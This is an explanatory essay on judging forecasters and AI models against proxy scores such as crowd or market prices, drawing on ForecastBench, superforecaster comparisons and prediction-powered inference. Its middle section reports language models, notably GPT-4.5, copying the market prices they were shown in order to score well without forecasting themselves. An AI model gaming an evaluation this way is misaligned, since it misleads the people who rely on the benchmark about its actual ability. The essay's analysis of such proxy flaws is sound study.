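When the answers arrive, the organisation scores the same people on the same questions twice, once against the crowd and once against the truth, and compares the two rankings. Some disagreement between them will be luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule for judging how much. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ and they answer N questions, luck gives the gap between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of at most:

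δ / √N

For forecasts that differ by about 0.1 on 100 questions, this is 0.01, so a gap smaller than about 0.02 could easily be luck. In two tournaments the paper describes, less than 0.01 separated first place from third. So when a proxy and the real outcomes give different winners, the real outcomes may be the misleading ones.

The last step is to look separately at the questions where each person disagreed with the crowd. In an invented example, six people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the majority answer is right on 90 of them.

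| Forecaster | Answers that match the crowd | Correct answers | Departures from the crowd | Departures that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 96 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 0 | – |
| C | 89 | 81 | 11 | 1 |
| D | 78 | 72 | 22 | 2 |
| E | 67 | 63 | 33 | 3 |
| F | 56 | 54 | 44 | 4 |

B, who copied the crowd, scores ten points higher on agreement than A, who was the most accurate. A and C have almost the same agreement score, although A was right on eight of ten departures from the crowd and C on one of 11. Yet across the six people, agreement and accuracy have a correlation of 0.94, which most organisations would accept as proof that the proxy works. The correlation is high because D, E and F are poor forecasters who often depart from the crowd and are usually wrong when they do. With more poor forecasters, the correlation could be even higher, and A would still score below B.

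The same test works for probabilities. If f is a person's forecast, c is the crowd's and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the person's gain from departing from the crowd is:

gain = (c − o)² − (f − o)²

This is positive when the person's Brier score is better than the crowd's, and zero for anyone who copies the crowd. Such a gain can be measured only once the outcomes are known, because a proxy score counts every departure from the crowd as an error.

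### The original rule on ForecastBench

For its benchmark, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute asks language models every two weeks to estimate the probabilities of hundreds of future events. Half of the current questions are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions" about regularly published figures, such as share prices.

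Many market questions take months or years to resolve. Until a question resolved, *ForecastBench*, by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), originally scored each forecast nightly by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the day before. When the question resolved, the real outcome replaced the crowd's forecast. They argued that this gives a good estimate in the meantime because crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

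Suppose the market gives an event a 70% chance on the day forecasts are due. One model copies the price, and another says 90%.

| When the forecast is scored | Model that copied 70% | Model that said 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Next day, with the price still at 70% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Two months later, with the price at 85% | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| After the event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| If the event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.81 |

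Lower scores are better, so the copied price looks perfect on the first night. Scoring against a later crowd is fairer, because the crowd can adopt a view that only one forecaster held at the start. But it can also move towards a forecast for bad reasons, and on a question about the 2030s it may hardly move at all while people are using the score.

The rule for missing forecasts was generous in the same way. If a model didn't answer a market question, the benchmark filled in the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some people might find this too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the markets' websites.

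### The current rule and the models that copied

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a new ranking method. It adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question, so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the market's own Brier score. This can be worked out only after the question resolves, because it needs the real outcome. The adjusted score is:

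adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

This score is the gain from departing from the crowd, with the sign reversed, so a negative number is now good and copying the price exactly scores zero. New models appear on this leaderboard only after 50 days, because the Institute found that it needs about that long to estimate their performance reliably.

Scoring against outcomes didn't stop models from copying market forecasts. The benchmark gives entrants the market's forecast from the day it compiled the questions, typically ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that on 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5, then the top model on market questions, submitted exactly the price it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying works because market prices are usually good forecasts, but it reveals little about whether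 a model can forecast without them.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (August 2026) calculated what an entrant would score by copying the price it was shown, using the benchmark's published data on more than 420,000 forecasts of resolved market questions. Copying would earn 70.9 on the leaderboard's scale, where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The Institute runs some models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. These models typically scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price unchanged.

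That scale has its own flaw. The Institute adopted it in March 2026, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but acknowledged the error after a reader objected. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58 if they forecast 70%, and an index of 70 if they forecast 100%. The order of the leaderboard doesn't change, because taking the square root of each forecaster's average keeps the averages in the same order.

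### Who did better than the price

The Institute has detailed forecasts from 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Dominus calculates that on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market on the day forecasts were due. Departing from the market price therefore improved accuracy overall, although the original rule would have counted each departure as an error on the first night.

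The market price in this comparison was also more accurate than the one the superforecasters were given, which was up to ten days older. Across 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. The superforecasters could have looked up newer prices themselves, but their median forecast still beat the newer price.

The superforecasters beat the price across 57 questions with a p-value of 0.017, which would be fairly strong evidence if they were the only group tested. But Dominus ran the same test on 527 entries, and some would pass by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was significantly better than the price and 442 were significantly worse. The argument for taking the superforecasters' result at face value is that other people had singled them out before the analysis. The same applies to the company Cassi's AI system, which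 beat the price by slightly more.

The crowd's forecast was hard for nearly everyone to beat. For most of the 527 entries, distance from the price was a sign of error, so a proxy score would have been roughly right. It would have been wrong about the median superforecaster and probably about Cassi's system, the two entries that someone looking for the best forecasts would most want to find.

Subtracting the market's score from each model's score shows whether a model did better by departing from the market price, but it doesn't change which model ranks first. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that builds forecasting systems, points out that if all the models answer the same questions, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount. If they all do worse than the price, the one that copied it most closely still ranks first.

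The paper therefore predicts the outcomes twice, first from the market price alone and then from the price and a forecaster's probability together, and measures how much the second prediction improves on the first. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market's can still improve the prediction, for example by correctly judging whether the price is too high or too low but exaggerating the error. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a leading language model's forecast raised the probability given to what actually happened by only about 0.1%. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%. That second figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 23 people in a single round, but the difference is large.

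More elaborate AI systems may add more. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an AI agent that sees the market price, searches for news, and keeps a running summary of the evidence. On 200 resolved market questions from ForecastBench, the agent scored 2.3 index points higher than the market, a lead that could be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer on dataset questions, which had no market price and used simple historical frequencies as the baseline.

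### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had also become the first named entrant to rank above them on market questions. The Institute added that its superforecaster data dated from 2024, that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

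Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, objected in *Not So Fast* that the Institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with a single snapshot of people who had worked largely alone. It added that nobody knew whether the top systems were making their own forecasts or repackaging market prices. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points are reasonable. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and they could do little of either in the benchmark.

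Some of the apparent change came from the scale. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August, the superforecasters' figure had fallen to 75.6, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. Dominus explains that the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to each adjusted score before converting it to an index:

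- In April: 100 × (1 − √(0.056 − 0.017)) = 80.3
- In August: 100 × (1 − √(0.077 − 0.017)) = 75.6

The superforecasters' advantage over the market was 0.017 on both dates. The questions that resolved between them were harder for the market, which lowered everyone's index. An organisation that reports how well its proxy works should therefore keep the underlying scores as well as any rescaled number.

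The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Metaculus already compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions at the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points worse than the professionals. A consensus of every available model would therefore have been a poor proxy here, although a consensus of the best few was about as good as the professionals.

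### From questions that resolve to questions that do not

All of these tests use only resolved questions, which are not a random sample of the questions people care about. Questions with near deadlines resolve first, and many of them are almost settled when forecasters see them. In the ForecastBench data, about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Doing very well on such questions does not show that a proxy would work for a forecast about the next century.

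The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a rare chance to compare the two. In 2022, it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including some that might not materialise for decades. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

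On the resolved questions, the crowd's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat simply extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, so assuming that things would carry on as before worked well.

The superforecasters' consensus was a poor proxy for the truth on several questions about AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Both groups also greatly underestimated progress on three tests of language models. Scoring forecasters against the superforecasters' consensus would have penalised those who correctly expected faster progress.

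Both groups also made an error in the opposite direction, by overestimating carbon capture. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture, so an organisation couldn't have avoided both errors by choosing one group as its standard. Comparing the groups wouldn't have revealed the direction of the error either, because both were on the same side of the truth each time.

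The tournament also tested whether short-run accuracy can show whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the people who did best on the 38 questions had agreed about the risks by 2100, their view might deserve more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and views on each of the long-run risks, so these results give no reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists. Accuracy may still be useful for long-run questions, because 38 questions measure it only roughly, and accurate people might have better reasons for their views and still disagree.

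The tournament paid people for some forecasts by reciprocal scoring, so its data could also show whether people who predict others well are accurate themselves. The Institute's summary doesn't include that comparison. It would be worth doing when the next group of questions resolves in 2030, because the result would apply to the kind of question people use reciprocal scoring for.

A partial test is possible much sooner. An organisation can group its resolved questions by how long they took to resolve and measure the proxy's accuracy in each group. Suppose scores against the crowd identify the better of two forecasters 75% of the time on one-month questions, 68% on six-month questions and 60% on two-year questions. The organisation would then have good reason not to rely on the scores for a ten-year question, even if the average across all its questions looked respectable. If the figure stayed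 near 75% in every group, relying on the scores for longer questions would be more reasonable, though their accuracy could still fall.

### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Some questions, such as those about policy effects in the COVID-19 tournament, can never resolve in the real world. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking about simulated worlds, which they can run more than once.

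In one test, researchers run a city-building game to a chosen date, write a report on the state of the city, and ask language models what will happen next. They then replay the game 1,000 times from that date with different random events. If a disaster strikes in 15 of the replays, its true probability is about 1.5%. The researchers can compare a forecast with that probability immediately, instead of waiting for a single outcome that depends partly on luck.

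On 940 questions about rare events in these cities, all 24 models' forecasts were too high on average. The true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Scoring against the models' consensus would therefore have penalised a model that gave the true probabilities.

Another simulation covers the spread of a disease both with and without a vaccination campaign, so it can be used to check "what if" forecasts that real events can't. All 23 models in the main comparison forecast the epidemic under vaccination better than a calculation that ignored the vaccine. More capable models tended to do better.

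Success in a simulation may not carry over to real events. Models' rankings on the simulated questions were close to their rankings on two of three real forecasting benchmarks, but general ability could explain much of this similarity. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November article informed by talks with the Institute, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. How much worse they do on other kinds of question is still unknown.

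### Correcting a large proxy score with a small checked sample

Sometimes an organisation can check the truth of only a few items. Replication Markets, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, asked people to forecast whether about 3,000 published findings in the social sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Repeating a study is slow and expensive, so researchers could retest only a small share of the findings. The project used surrogate scores, which adjust for the crowd's estimated error rates, to award prizes for survey forecasts without waiting for the results.

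In a situation like this, the few known answers can do more than test the proxy. They can correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, it amounts to:

corrected average = proxy average on all items − (proxy average on the checked sample − true average on the checked sample)

The part in brackets is an estimate of the proxy's bias. Suppose a panel of AI judges accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers as correct. A developer then has experts check 200 of the answers, chosen at random:

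| | Really correct | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts | 142 | 22 |
| Panel rejects | 2 | 34 |

The panel accepted 164 of these 200 answers (82%), but only 144 (72%) were correct. Its acceptance rate overstated accuracy by ten percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%.

If the developer had ignored the panel and used the experts' figure of 72%, the standard error would have been √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. It is more precise because it uses the panel's scores to adjust for the 200 answers, which happened to be slightly better than the rest, with an acceptance rate of 82% instead of 80%. The developer would have to pay for about 356 expert checks to get the same precision without the panel.

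The correction can also change which of two models scores higher. If the panel gives a second model 76% and overrates it by only two points, the corrected scores are 70% for the first model and 74% for the second. The developer needs a checked sample for each model to discover this, because a panel may be more lenient towards a model that makes the same mistakes as the panel's members.

The method requires a random sample, but the forecasting questions that resolve first are not a random sample of the whole set, so the proxy's bias on them may differ from its bias on the others. Researchers who repeat studies can choose them at random, though they may be tempted to choose the cheapest. The correction also applies only to the average. In the example, it shows that about 11% of the answers are wrong ones that the panel accepted, but not which ones.

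Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge used as a proxy is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the number of checks needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly assesses 90% of those answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all of the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and its only mistakes are rejecting another 10% that are correct. Half of its rejections are then unjustified, and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.67. With the best possible weight on the judge's verdicts and an unlimited supply of them, the number of checks needed falls by the square of that correlation, or 44%, so the developer would need 56 checks to learn as much as from 100 checks without the judge.

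The limit matters most for the newest models, since any available judge is likely to be weaker than they are. A judge that is much better than the model it grades can save more. For example, ForecastBench's market price was more accurate than most of the entries, so it could be useful for scoring them, but less so for the few that matched or beat it.

A developer who can check only a limited number of answers can learn more by concentrating on those that differ from the crowd's. Suppose a model gives the panel's majority answer to 9,500 of 10,000 questions and a different answer to the other 500. Experts check 100 random answers from each group and find that the model is right on 97 of those that match the majority and 60 of those that don't. At those rates, the model would be right on 9,215 of the 9,500 and 300 of the 500, for a total of 9,515.

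The model's agreement score (95%) is close to its estimated accuracy (95.2%) because the proxy's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. About 285 wrong answers were counted as correct because they matched the majority, and about 300 correct answers were counted as wrong because they didn't. A simple random sample of 200 answers would have included only about ten that differed from the majority, too few to show that most such answers were correct.
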